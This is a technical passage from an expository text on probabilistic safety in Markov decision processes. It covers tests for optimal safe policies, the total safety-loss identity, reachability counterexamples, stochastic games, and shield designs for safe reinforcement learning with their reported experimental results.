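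Solving the interval MDP can also take a long time. *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) presents a solver and tests it on 35 interval MDPs, which range from a few tens to tens of millions of transitions. On ordinary processors the solver was on average 2 to 4 times faster than PRISM and an earlier specialised tool, and a graphics card gave speedups of 50 to 200 times. When the time horizon is unlimited, the solver stops once the latest update is small, which does not bound the error. IMPaCT uses interval iteration instead.

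A certificate can make up for an unreliable stopping rule here too. Suppose every point in the continuous space takes the value v of its cell, and each cell has an action whose worst-case sum is at least v. The actual sum for that action at any point in the cell is at least the worst case, so v satisfies the inequality throughout the continuous space. Therefore v is a lower bound on the safety of the original system, and 1 − v is a barrier function that is constant on each cell.

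Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that, under their assumptions, the bounds from cells converge to the best achievable safety as the cells shrink. Barrier functions with a single allowance β have no such guarantee, but they usually require less computation.

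## Checking a policy against the safety value, action by action

Anyone who knows V* can test a policy one action at a time. In a finite MDP, a policy attains the safety value from a state s exactly when every action it may take after any history it can produce from s is value-preserving. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove this for all policies, including those that use memory or chance.

In the running example, the only value-preserving actions are climbing at A and descending at B. A walker who starts at A therefore has a safety of 0.855 only if she always climbs at A and descends at B. If she returns from the ridge even one time in a million, her safety drops by about 9 in 100 million.

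Actions after histories that cannot occur do not affect a policy's safety. From B, the policy "cross, descend" attains V*(B) = 0.95, because a walker who descends at once never reaches A. From A, the same policy has a safety of only 0.8.

The theorem also compactly describes the optimal policies, even though there can be infinitely many because a policy may depend on the whole history. Deleting every action with a positive safety loss leaves a smaller MDP in which every policy is optimal for safety. Shields can start from this smaller MDP, and so can methods that look for the highest reward among the safest policies.

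### Why the test works

Suppose a policy π takes only value-preserving actions, and let sₙ be the state after n steps. Value-preserving actions leave the expected value of V* unchanged, so the certificate argument from the previous section, with v = V*, gives

V*(s) = E[V*(sₙ)] ≤ probability of avoiding bad states for n steps

As n grows, the right-hand side falls to Safe(s, π). So Safe(s, π) is at least V*(s), and it cannot be more.

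Busatto-Gaston and colleagues give a longer argument that, unlike the shorter one, requires a finite model. They divide n-step histories into those that have reached a certainly safe state and those that are still undecided. V* and the policy's own safety agree on the first group, and the probability of the second group tends to 0 as n grows.

For the other direction, suppose that, with probability p > 0, π produces a particular history ending in a state t, and that it then takes an action with loss ℓ > 0 with probability q > 0. Whatever π does later, its safety from that point is at most V*(t) − qℓ. Suppose we change π so that after this history it switches permanently to a best policy for t. The new policy has safety V*(t) from there and behaves like π if that history does not occur. It is therefore safer than π by at least p · q · ℓ, so π was not optimal.

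### The total safety loss of a policy

The same calculation shows how far a policy falls short. An action with loss ℓ lowers the expected value of V* by exactly ℓ. Adding up the first n steps gives

E[V*(sₙ)] = V*(s) − expected sum of the losses in the first n steps

Two bounds hold for the left-hand side. It is at most the probability of surviving n steps, for the same reason as before. It is also at least Safe(s, π), because V*(sₙ) is at least the safety of whatever π does from then on. The probability of surviving n steps falls to Safe(s, π) as n grows, so the left-hand side tends to Safe(s, π) too. Therefore

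Safe(s, π) = V*(s) − expected total safety loss of π from s

This identity holds for every policy. It implies the theorem because losses are never negative, so their total is 0 only if every action π may take has zero loss.

The policy "cross, descend" loses 0.055 once, at the start, so its safety is 0.855 − 0.055 = 0.8. A walker who returns from the ridge once to fetch a forgotten rope, and otherwise climbs and descends, reaches the ridge with probability 0.9 and loses 0.095 by returning. Her total loss is 0.9 × 0.095 = 0.0855, so her safety is 0.855 − 0.0855 = 0.7695.

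Consider now a walker who always climbs at A and always returns from B. Each climb kills her with probability 0.05, so she makes 20 climbs on average. Ten of them leave her at A, nine take her to the ridge, and the last kills her. She loses 0.095 on each of the nine returns:

9 × 0.095 = 0.855

That equals V*(A), so her safety is 0 and she is certain to reach X eventually, although no single action loses her more than 0.095.

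All her fatal falls happen while she is climbing, yet the entire 0.855 comes from returning, because each return makes her climb again.

The damage grows faster than the frequency of the mistake. Suppose she always climbs at A and, each time she is on the ridge, returns with probability q. She visits the ridge 0.9/(1 − 0.9q) times on average and loses 0.095q per visit:

| Probability of returning | Average visits to B | Total loss | Safety from A |
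|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.855 |
| 0.01 | 0.908 | 0.0009 | 0.854 |
| 0.1 | 0.989 | 0.0094 | 0.846 |
| 0.5 | 1.636 | 0.0777 | 0.777 |
| 0.9 | 4.737 | 0.405 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 8.257 | 0.777 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.855 | 0 |

Returning half the time reduces the probability of avoiding bad states by less than a tenth as much as returning every time does, because a walker who sometimes descends soon leaves the loop.

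The identity also limits how many mistakes an agent can make. A policy's total loss cannot exceed V*(s), so if Δ is the smallest positive loss in the model, the policy takes actions with a positive loss at most V*(s)/Δ times on average. In the example, this limit is 0.855/0.055, or about 15.5. So in any finite MDP, an agent that survives forever makes only finitely many such mistakes, with probability 1.

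### Why the test fails for reaching a goal

This test is not enough when the agent must reach a goal, as the earlier example of the walker who could wait on the ridge showed. In the simplest case, an agent stands at an open door and can either wait or step through to the goal. Both actions keep its best chance of reaching the goal at 1, so it can pass the test at every step by waiting and never reach the goal.

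The proof fails at the inequality. The expected value after n steps is still 1, but the agent may not have arrived by then, since the state at the door also has value 1. In the safety problem, an agent meets the objective by avoiding the bad states at every step, whereas an agent with a goal must also eventually reach it.

The other direction still holds. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues show that a policy that maximizes the probability of reaching the goal takes only value-preserving actions, where "value" now means that maximum probability. Allowing only value-preserving actions therefore keeps every optimal policy, along with some useless ones.

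In *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games*, Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2012) call a policy proper if it is certain to end either at the goal or in a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. A policy that takes only value-preserving actions attains the best chance of reaching the goal if it is also proper. In their example, one action leads to a second state and back, while the other leads to a fair coin toss between the goal and failure. The best chance is 0.5 in both states of the loop, so going round preserves the value. An agent that always goes round never reaches the goal, but one that chooses the coin toss with any positive probability per visit reaches it with probability 0.5.

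In a finite MDP, an agent can get a proper policy by choosing at random among the value-preserving actions. If this policy could trap the agent away from the goal, no value-preserving action would lead out of the trap. Even an optimal policy could not escape, so the maximum probability of reaching the goal from there would be 0.

A policy can be proper and still very slow. On the Frozen Lake grid described in the first section, Storm returned a policy that maximised the chance of reaching the gem but took about 345 steps on average, against about 34 for the quickest such policy. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues compared the two kinds of policy on 100 random grids. Storm's took at least ten times as long on 69 of them, and at least a thousand times as long on 23. Their method uses only value-preserving actions and minimises the expected number of steps, which also rules out waiting forever.

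### Two tests from dynamic programming

The distinction between staying safe and reaching a goal goes back to work on dynamic programming in the 1960s. If an agent incurs a cost of 1 when it first enters a bad state and nothing otherwise, its expected total cost is its probability of entering a bad state. If it receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches a goal and nothing otherwise, its expected total reward is its probability of reaching the goal. Staying safe therefore means minimising non-negative costs, while reaching a goal means maximising non-negative rewards.

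Strauch (1966) studied the cost version of the problem in *Negative dynamic programming*. Ross (1972) credits him, in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, with the result that a policy is optimal if it always takes an action that attains the minimum in the optimality equation. In the safety problem, these are the value-preserving actions.

For rewards, David Blackwell proved a different test, which uses the policy's own values instead of the optimal ones. A policy is optimal exactly when its own values satisfy the optimality equation, or in other words, when no agent can gain by deviating for one step and then returning to the policy. Ross shows by counterexample that each test fails for the other problem:

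| Test | Staying safe | Reaching a goal |
|---|---|---|
| The policy takes only value-preserving actions | Proves it optimal | Not enough |
| The policy's own values satisfy the optimality equation | Not enough | Proves it optimal |

One of Ross's counterexamples can be read as a safety problem. A climber on a ledge can stay there, which is perfectly safe, or jump to her death. Suppose her policy is to jump. If she stays for one step and then returns to the policy, she still dies, so no one-step deviation helps. The same is true if she stays for any finite number of steps before jumping. The policy's safety value on the ledge is 0, which satisfies the optimality equation even though V* there is 1.

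When the aim is to reach a goal, the argument works because any success happens after finitely many steps. If deviating from the policy for one step does not help, then by induction deviating for n steps does not help either, for any n. An alternative policy's chance of reaching the goal within n steps is therefore at most the original policy's overall chance, and letting n grow extends this bound to the alternative's overall chance. An agent at the door that always waits fails this test, because one step through the door raises its chance from 0 to 1.

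Dubins and Savage used this second test to prove that bold play is optimal in an unfavourable casino, by showing that its chance of success satisfies the optimality equation. A fair casino shows why the first test is not enough. A gambler who has i dollars and wants N has a best chance of i/N, and any fair bet preserves it if she can afford the stake and stakes no more than she still needs. If she must stake at least a dollar each time, she attains i/N. But if she may also stake nothing, she can preserve her best chance forever by never betting, and so never reach N.

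Policy iteration does not get stuck on the ledge, because the graph search has already set the value there to 1. Once the search has fixed the value of every certainly safe state at 1, a policy is optimal if its own probability of avoiding bad states satisfies the optimality equation.

Ross also gives a version of the second test for costs that needs no graph search. In a finite model, a deterministic memoryless policy is optimal if every alternative action is strictly worse when evaluated with the policy's own values. The policy "climb, descend" has a risk of 0.145 at A and 0.05 at B. Crossing at A has a risk of 0.2, and returning once from B and then resuming the policy has a risk of 0.145. Both alternatives are strictly worse, so the policy is optimal, and the test doesn't require computing V*. On the ledge, staying for one step ties with jumping, so the test is inconclusive.

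To prove this, Ross discounts the costs, so that a failure counts for slightly less the later it comes. If the discount is small enough, the strict inequalities still hold. In a discounted problem, a policy whose own costs satisfy the optimality equation is optimal, so this policy is optimal for every sufficiently small discount. Letting the discount go to zero shows that the policy is also optimal for the original problem.

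### Thrifty and equalising policies

Dubins and Savage split optimality into two conditions, which explain both the door and the ledge. A policy is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty (or conserving) and equalising. It is thrifty if it gives up none of the achievable value at any step, and equalising if, in the long run, the agent obtains almost everything it could still have obtained.

*On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (Sudderth, 1972) restates Dubins and Savage's result in standard probability theory and adds conditions for strategies that are only nearly optimal. *Characterization of Optimal Strategies in Dynamic Games* (Groenewegen, 1981) extends the result to processes in continuous time and with several players. *Two Characterizations of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (Karatzas and Sudderth, 2010) describes it as holding in great generality.

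Waiting at the door is thrifty but not equalising, since the agent could always still get a success that it never collects. In the safety problem, every policy is equalising. The probability of having survived n steps, minus the expected value of V*(sₙ), is the minimal risk the agent still faces, and the two bounds in the proof of the identity show that this difference tends to 0 under any policy. Checking single actions is therefore enough, because thrift is the only condition left to check. The climber who jumps is also equalising, because she faces no further risk once she is dead, so she fails only on thrift, with a loss of 1.

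Discounting also removes the problem of the door. *Thirfty and equalizing policies*, a 2023 chapter of course notes, shows that a policy in a discounted problem is equalising exactly when the expected discounted value of the future tends to 0, which always happens if rewards are bounded. If each step of delay multiplies the goal's value by 0.99, waiting once at the door has a loss of 0.01, so an agent that takes only value-preserving actions goes through without waiting.

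### Infinitely many actions

The identity holds for any number of actions, but an optimal policy may not exist when there are infinitely many. In the example by Kiefer and colleagues from the first section, where each action is safer than the last, no policy attains the supremum V* = 1. Because V* is 1, the safety loss of action aᵢ equals its immediate risk, 1/2^(i+1).

Every memoryless policy fails there because its expected total loss is 1. If the agent always takes aₖ, it loses 1/2^(k+1) at each step and survives for 2^(k+1) steps on average, including the final one. Mixing actions at random does not help, because the average loss per step is still a fixed positive number and the expected number of steps is its reciprocal, so the total is still 1.

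Moving down the list at every step succeeds because the losses halve each time, so their total stays small. The same method works in any MDP with infinitely many actions. To come within ε of V*, the agent takes an action with a loss of at most ε/2 at the first step, at most ε/4 at the second, and so on. Such actions always exist because V*(s) is the supremum of the action values. The agent only needs to remember how many steps it has taken.

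Having infinitely many states does not cause this problem for safety. If each state has finitely many actions, at least one of them attains the maximum and is therefore value-preserving. By the first proof in this section, a policy that always takes such an action is optimal.

When the aim is to reach a goal, a process with infinitely many states may have no optimal policy, even with only two actions in each state. Ross recounts an example of Strauch's with states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state i, the agent can stop and collect a reward of 1 − 1/i, or collect nothing and move on to state i + 1. The reward can be read as the probability of reaching a goal. The agent can bring this probability as close to 1 as it likes by moving on for long enough before it stops, so every state has value 1 and moving on always preserves the value. But an agent that always moves on never reaches the goal,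 and one that stops in state i falls short of the value by 1/i.

### Playing against an opponent

If an opponent also chooses actions and tries to bring about a bad state, V*(s) is the highest probability of safety that the agent can guarantee against any opponent. When both choose simultaneously, the agent may have to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the test applies to its mixture of actions. A mixture passes in state s if the average of V* over the next states is at least V*(s), whatever the opponent does.

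An agent whose mixtures all pass is safe with probability at least V*(s). Kiefer and colleagues prove this in the same way as for MDPs, except that the expected value of V* may rise when the opponent plays badly. If the agent has finitely many actions in each state, every state has a mixture that passes, so the agent has an optimal memoryless strategy even with infinitely many states.

Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger give another proof for finite games. Once the agent fixes its mixtures, the opponent faces an ordinary MDP in which it tries to reach a bad state. The vector 1 − V* satisfies the inequalities of the linear program for that MDP, so the opponent reaches a bad state from s with probability at most 1 − V*(s).

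In a game, an optimal strategy can fail the test after the opponent has made a mistake. Suppose the opponent moves first and can send the agent either to a state where its safety is 0.5 whatever it does, or to one where it can choose between certain safety and a fair coin toss. The starting value is 0.5, because a competent opponent chooses the first state. An agent that would toss the coin in the second state still guarantees 0.5 from the start, so its strategy is optimal from the start, even though tossing the coin has a loss of 0.5. Passing the test is equivalent to being optimal only if the strategy must be optimal from every position that can arise, including those that follow an opponent's mistakes.

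The second test, which uses the strategy's own values, also fails in games, and setting the certainly safe states to 1 no longer repairs it. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a game in which the agent, in one state, can either take a gamble that is safe with probability 1/3 or hand the move to the opponent. The opponent can hand it back or send the agent to a gamble that is safe with probability 2/3. Write v for the value in the agent's state and w for the value in the opponent's state. The optimality equations are

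- v = max{1/3, w}
- w = min{2/3, v}

Every pair with v = w between 1/3 and 2/3 solves the equations. If the agent's strategy is to take its gamble, the opponent's best reply is to hand back any move it receives, so both states have a value of 1/3 and no single-step change looks better. But if the agent always hands over the move, an opponent who always hands it back keeps the agent safe forever. The opponent therefore does best to send the agent to the better gamble, and the true value is 2/3.

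Neither state is certainly safe, so the graph search cannot help. The improvement method of Chatterjee and colleagues needs an extra step that compares whole strategies by solving a second, turn-based game. An earlier version of their work contained a theorem that such improvements always converge to the value. They report that the theorem was wrong and could not be repaired, and they prove convergence for a modified algorithm.

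Even in a small game, a player trying to reach a target may have no optimal strategy. Kiefer and colleagues describe a game where a runner hiding behind a bush wants to get home, while an opponent holds a single snowball. In each round, the runner hides or runs, and the opponent simultaneously waits or throws. If she runs and the opponent throws, she loses. If she runs while the opponent waits, or hides while the opponent throws, she gets home. If she hides and the opponent waits, they play another round. By running with probability ε in every round, she gets home with probability at least 1 − ε, so the value is 1. No strategy attains this value. If she never runs, the opponent can wait forever, and if she runs with positive probability in some round, the opponent can throw in that round.

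### Errors in the computed safety value

Most programs return bounds on V* instead of its exact value. Suppose that l(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ u(s) in every state. Then the safety loss of an action a in s lies between

l(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) · u(s′) and u(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) · l(s′)

If the first number is positive, a is not value-preserving. The bounds can rarely show directly that a loss is exactly 0. But every state has at least one value-preserving action, so if the bounds rule out all actions but one, the remaining action has loss 0.

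In the running example, two rounds of interval iteration are enough to identify the value-preserving actions. They place V*(A) between 0.8275 and 0.925, and V*(B) at exactly 0.95. Crossing therefore has a loss of at least 0.0275, and returning a loss of at least 0.025. Climbing and descending are the only actions left, so both must be value-preserving, even though the bounds on V*(A) are still about 0.1 apart.

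When two actions tie for the best, elimination may never show that both are optimal, however many rounds it runs. An exact method, such as policy iteration with fractions, can confirm the tie.

A policy can be unsafe even if every action it takes has a computed loss below a small tolerance. Suppose a state D has two actions. "Go" leads to a certainly safe state or a bad state, with probability 0.5 each. "Stall" leads to a bad state with probability 0.000001 and otherwise back to D. V*(D) is 0.5, and stalling has a loss of only 0.0000005, so a policy that always stalls passes a test with a tolerance of 0.000001. But it stalls a million times on average before reaching a bad state, so its total loss is 0.5 and its safety is 0. A tolerance of δ per action limits the total loss to δT over T steps, and gives no useful limit over unlimited time.

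An error in V* can also mislead an agent that picks the best-looking action. Suppose the program returns 0.500001 for V*(D) instead of 0.5. Stalling then appears to be worth 0.999999 × 0.500001, or about 0.5000005, which is more than the 0.5 for going. The agent therefore stalls every time and is certain to fail. In general, if u exceeds V* by at most ε, the action that looks best under u has a loss of at most ε, but the agent may incur that loss at every step.

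If the program instead returns 0.499999, stalling appears to be worth slightly less than that and going is still worth 0.5, so the agent goes. Some underestimates are harmful, but if an underestimate v satisfies the certificate inequality, an agent that picks the best-looking action according to v has a safety of at least v(s) from state s. Value iteration from below produces such vectors when its arithmetic is exact, but value iteration from above does not. The walker who planned only one step ahead, and so climbed and returned until she fell, was following the starting vector of value iteration from above.

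## Building a shield from the safety value

A shield must allow or block each action an agent proposes without information about what the agent would do in other states. It is safe for a risk threshold λ if every agent using it reaches a bad state with probability at most λ. It is fully permissive if it never interferes with an agent whose policy would meet the threshold without it.

### The classical shield

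*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents shields for tasks in which the agent must never reach a bad state. The shield allows an action only if every state the action may lead to is certainly safe. In a certainly safe state, the allowed actions are exactly the value-preserving ones, so the rule generalizes to blocking every action with a positive safety loss.

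This shield is both safe and fully permissive when the start is certainly safe and λ is 0, because the policies with no risk are then exactly those that take only value-preserving actions, by the test in the previous section. The same argument works from any other start if λ equals the minimal risk there. For the walker at A with λ = 0.145, the shield blocks crossing and returning, which leaves only "climb, then descend", and no other policy meets that threshold.

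Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. After each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. When the level is too low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. The designer needs to know which flows are possible but not how likely they are, as in the graph search for certainly safe states.

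The classical shield is too strict when λ is larger than the minimal risk. With λ = 0.2, the walker may cross at once, but the shield still makes her climb. In a certainly safe state, it blocks any action with even a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a state that is not certainly safe. If every state leaks, the shield is too permissive. No action has a positive loss, so it blocks nothing.

### δ-shields

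Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, relaxed the rule by comparing each action with the safest one available. Write risk(s, a) = 1 − Q*(s, a) for the risk of taking a in s and acting as safely as possible afterwards. For a number δ between 0 and 1, their shield allows a if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ minimal risk of s

With δ = 1 the shield allows only value-preserving actions, and with δ = 0 it allows all actions. With δ = 0.5 it allows an action if it is at most twice as dangerous as the safest one. The walker may then cross, because the danger of crossing, 0.2, is less than twice the minimum of 0.145. She may not return from the ridge, because the danger of returning, 0.145, is almost three times the minimum there, 0.05. The shield allows at least one action in every state.

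In certainly safe states, the minimal risk is 0, so an action with any risk fails this rule's test for every δ above 0, and the shield acts just like the classical one. An additive δ-shield avoids this by allowing every action whose safety loss is at most a fixed threshold.

Neither version limits the total risk. With an allowance of 0.1, every action in the running example passes, because the largest loss is 0.095. The walker can therefore keep climbing and returning until she falls. The multiplicative shield fails in the same way for δ = 0.3.

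A limit on the risk of each action has the same weakness. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield that allows an action if the agent could still keep its risk over the next h steps to at most θ. If no action passes, the shield allows those whose safety is within κ of the best. Climbing and returning each have a risk of at most 0.145 over any horizon, so both always pass when θ = 0.15. According to the paper, an agent may reach states where the guarantee no longer holds.

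Jansen and colleagues also acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can make a violation likely. They consider a stricter rule, which assumes that the agent will do the most dangerous thing possible after the current action and allows the action only if its risk is still at most λ. This rule is safe, but it can leave the agent with no action or favour the wrong one. After a climb, the worst the walker can do is climb and return for ever, so the rule gives climbing a risk of 1. With λ = 0.2, the rule would force her to cross. With λ = 0.15, it would block both actions at A, even though "climb, then descend" has a risk of only 0.145.

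The experiments by Jansen and colleagues tested whether a δ-shield helps an agent that is still learning. In Pac-Man, the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The researchers estimated the ghosts' behaviour from games in smaller mazes and built an MDP from the positions alone, since the dots do not affect safety. For one maze this cut the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹². Storm then computed the risk of capture over the next 10 steps for each decision, which took about six hours for the largest maze. The agent received 10 points per dot, lost 1 per step, and gained or lost 500 for clearing the maze or being caught. Over 300 training episodes, the averages were:

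| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the agent from being surrounded, but the shield still raised its score. In a second experiment, a forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting other forklifts. The shield acted only at the crossings nearest the exit. The success rate was 16% without a shield, 31% with two shielded crossings, 59% with four and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight crossings made little difference.

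### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A better rule cannot completely remove the conflict between safety and permissiveness. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP with no shield that is both safe and fully permissive.

The example for λ = 0.5 has five states: a start, a left room, a right room, a safe state and a bad state. A fair coin toss sends the agent from the start to one of the two rooms. In each room, the agent can be careful, which leads to the safe state, or reckless, which leads to the bad state.

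An agent that is reckless on the left and careful on the right has a risk of exactly 0.5, so a fully permissive shield must let it be reckless on the left. An agent that is careful on the left and reckless on the right also has a risk of 0.5, so the shield must let it be reckless on the right. A third agent is reckless in both rooms. On the left, the shield receives the same history and proposal from this agent as from the first, so it allows the action. On the right, it receives the same history and proposal as from the second, so it allows that action too. The shield therefore leaves the third agent's behavior unchanged, with a risk of 1.

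The risk is a sum over both rooms, but the agent enters only one in any run. In the left room, the shield would need information about what the agent would have done in the right room.

We can adapt the example to other thresholds by changing the first step. For λ = 0.1, the start can lead to each room with probability 0.05, straight to the bad state with probability 0.05, and otherwise to the safe state. Being reckless in one room then gives a risk of 0.1, and being reckless in both gives 0.15.

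The same conflict arises for the walker with λ = 0.2. Suppose that she starts by climbing, and consider what she may do next:

| Still at A after the first climb | On the ridge after the first climb | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| cross | descend | 0.1725 |
| climb on, then descend | return once, then climb and descend | 0.18775 |
| cross | return once, then climb and descend | 0.21525 |

The first two policies meet the threshold, so a fully permissive shield must let her cross in one case and return in the other. A shield that allows both moves cannot stop the third policy, which exceeds the threshold.

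The theorem need not apply to a shield if the agent gives it more information. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the agent also declares how it divides its remaining risk among the possible next states, so the shield can check the sum over both rooms.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Without such a declaration, a shield needs an assumption about the branches the agent did not enter. Heck and colleagues define one shield that uses the best case for those branches and another that uses the worst case.

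The optimistic shield keeps a running tally of risk. At each step it adds

(probability of the history so far) × (safety loss of the proposed choice)

The probability of the history depends on both the agent's random choices and the random results of its actions. If the agent chooses at random, the loss is the average over the actions it may take. The shield allows the choice if the tally does not exceed λ minus the minimal risk at the start. Otherwise, it permits only value-preserving actions.

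This shield is fully permissive. A policy's risk equals the minimal risk plus its expected total loss, and the tally counts only the part of that total on the agent's actual path. If the total is within the limit, the tally is too. But the shield is not safe, because the tally can stay within the limit on every path while the total over all paths exceeds it. The shield guarantees only that some policy meeting the threshold makes the same choices along the current path.

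The gap can be large. With λ = 0.2, the limit on the walker's tally is 0.055. Suppose her first climb leaves her at A, which happens with probability 0.5, and she then keeps climbing and returning. Her first return adds at most 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.095, or about 0.021. Each later return adds at most 0.45 times as much as the one before, because the history becomes less likely with every climb. The tally never exceeds 0.039, so the shield never intervenes and she eventually falls. An agent that always tries to climb and return therefore has a risk of more than 0.6 behind a shield with a threshold of 0.2.

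The pessimistic shield starts from the highest risk that any policy could produce and keeps a running total of reductions in that risk. At each step it adds the amount by which the choice lowers the highest possible risk, multiplied by the probability of the history. Until the total reaches the highest possible risk at the start minus λ, the shield permits only value-preserving actions.

The walker's worst-case risk at A is 1, so with λ = 0.2 she needs a tally of 0.8. Crossing at once lowers this risk to 0.2, which is just enough, so the shield allows it. If she climbs first and is still at A, crossing adds only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the tally, so the shield makes her climb again. The shield therefore blocks the policy, even though the policy's true risk is only 0.1725.

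The pessimistic shield is always safe. It blocks a choice only if some policy that makes the same choices on this path exceeds the threshold. Such a policy almost always exists in models where a careless agent can do a lot of harm on other branches. Both shields take few resources to run because they store only the tally and the probability of the history.

### Saturated shields

Some safe shields between these extremes would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. Heck and colleagues call them saturated. In the example with two rooms and λ = 0.5, one saturated shield allows recklessness only on the left and another only on the right. A third allows the agent to be reckless with probability at most 0.3 on the left and at most 0.7 on the right. The two limits must always add up to 1.

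Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every threshold that some policy can meet. The proof gives no general method for finding one, but a linear program can find one if the MDP has no cycles. Of the two simpler designs, the pessimistic shield allows only policies that all saturated shields allow. The optimistic shield allows every choice that at least one saturated shield allows after the same history, so it combines permissions that are safe separately but not together.

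### Building a shield from logged histories

A designer who knows how an agent tends to behave can use the available risk to allow the actions the agent is likely to choose. Heck and colleagues start with the shield that allows only value-preserving actions and go through a log of the agent's past proposals, each with the history that led to it. For each proposal, a program computes the highest risk of any agent that the shield would allow if the proposal were added. It adds the proposal only if that risk is at most λ.

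To compute the highest risk, the program works backwards through the logged histories and takes the most dangerous permitted choice at each one. After any history outside the log, the shield allows only value-preserving actions, so the program uses the minimal risk. For the walker with λ = 0.2, a log with three entries could give:

| History | Proposal | Highest risk if added | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
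| climbed once, still at A | cross | 0.1725 | add |
| climbed once, now on the ridge | return | 0.21525 | reject |
| at the start | cross | 0.2 | add |

The third proposal fits because crossing at the start and climbing at the start are alternatives, so their risks are not added together. If the second entry came first, the program would accept returning, with a highest risk of 0.18775, and would later reject crossing after the failed climb. Accepting a useless proposal early in the log can therefore leave too little room for the risk of a useful one later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early entries with another shield.

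Every shield built this way is safe and handles each logged proposal exactly as some saturated shield would. For histories that are not in the log, it is as strict as the classical shield.

The log can also grow while the agent is running. In this online version, the shield blocks a risky proposal the first time it appears. After the episode, the program adds the proposal to the log if it can do so safely, and the agent may act on it in later episodes. The agent needs no training data, and each episode meets the threshold.

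Updating the shield after every step instead would be a mistake, because the agent's overall behavior can be unsafe even if every shield along the way is safe. In the example with two rooms, suppose an agent enters the left room and proposes to be reckless. The program can safely add this proposal, so it allows the action. If the coin had sent the agent to the right room, the program would have added recklessness there and allowed it too. The agent is therefore reckless in whichever room it enters, so its risk is 1.

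### When a shield needs memory

Whether an action keeps the total risk within the threshold can depend on what the agent did before. Suppose an agent faces two optional gambles in a row, followed by one it cannot avoid, and each gamble has a 10% chance of leading to a bad state. With λ = 0.2, the agent can take one optional gamble, for a total risk of 0.19, but not both, for a total risk of 0.271. The shield therefore needs a record of whether the agent took the first gamble to decide whether to allow the second.

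A memoryless shield decides using only the current state and the proposed choice. To stay safe here, it has to rule out one of the optional gambles permanently or limit how often the agent may take each. For the walker with λ = 0.2, it cannot let her return whenever she likes, because she might keep returning forever. A shield with memory can let her return once, but a memoryless shield can only let her return with a limited probability, at most about 0.41 on each visit if it allows no other risky choice.

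A memoryless shield takes less storage than one that depends on history, and it generalises faster, because accepting an action in a state accepts it for every history that leads to that state. It works well if most of the risk comes from a few states, or if the agent seldom repeats the same history.

### The experiments by Heck and colleagues

Heck and colleagues compared all these shields on four models. One is a corridor of 15 slippery cells with a pit. Two are drone deliveries, with about 1,900 and 87,000 states, in which the drone has to avoid other drones. The last is a power management problem with 797 states, in which a device tries to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. In all four, the minimal risk at the start is 0.

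Each model had three agents: a greedy one that pursued only reward, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. With three thresholds for each model, this gave 36 combinations. The offline shields, which are built from a log before use, learned from a million steps of the agent's behaviour. In the selection below, the first number is the shielded agent's risk and the second is the share of its proposals that the shield allowed.

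| Model, agent and threshold | Classical | Additive δ | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy, 0.1 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0.100; 20% | 0; 2% |
| Power, greedy, 0.05 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.047; 84% | 0.050; 85% | 0.044; 84% |
| Power, random, 0.05 | 0; 80% | 0.131; 100% | 0.005; 83% | 0.006; 84% | 0.037; 99% |
| Small drone, greedy, 0.2 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% | 0.054; 24% |
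| Small drone, random, 0.2 | 0; 72% | 0.052; 84% | 0; 72% | 0; 72% | 0.027; 81% |
| Large drone, greedy, 0.2 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% | 0; 16% |

With the additive δ-shield, the risk exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations. In the power model the shield allowed every action, so the greedy agent's risk was 0.479 with or without it, even when the threshold was 0.01. In the corridor with a threshold of 0.1, it blocked as much as the classical shield. In a few cases, such as the greedy agent on the large drone model, it met the threshold and allowed more than any of the safe shields. But a user would have to check that each agent meets the threshold, because the shield's rule does not guarantee it.

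The multiplicative δ-shield behaved exactly like the classical shield throughout, as it must when the minimal risk is 0. The pessimistic shield allowed almost the same share of actions as the classical one. The optimistic shield was far too permissive for some agents. In the corridor, it let the random agent take any action at all three thresholds, with a risk of about 0.73.

The shields built from logs met every threshold and usually allowed more proposals than the other safe designs. With the greedy agent on the small drone model, the offline shield used the entire permitted risk of 0.2 and allowed 66% of the proposals, three times as many as the classical shield. The online shield did almost as well without any data in advance.

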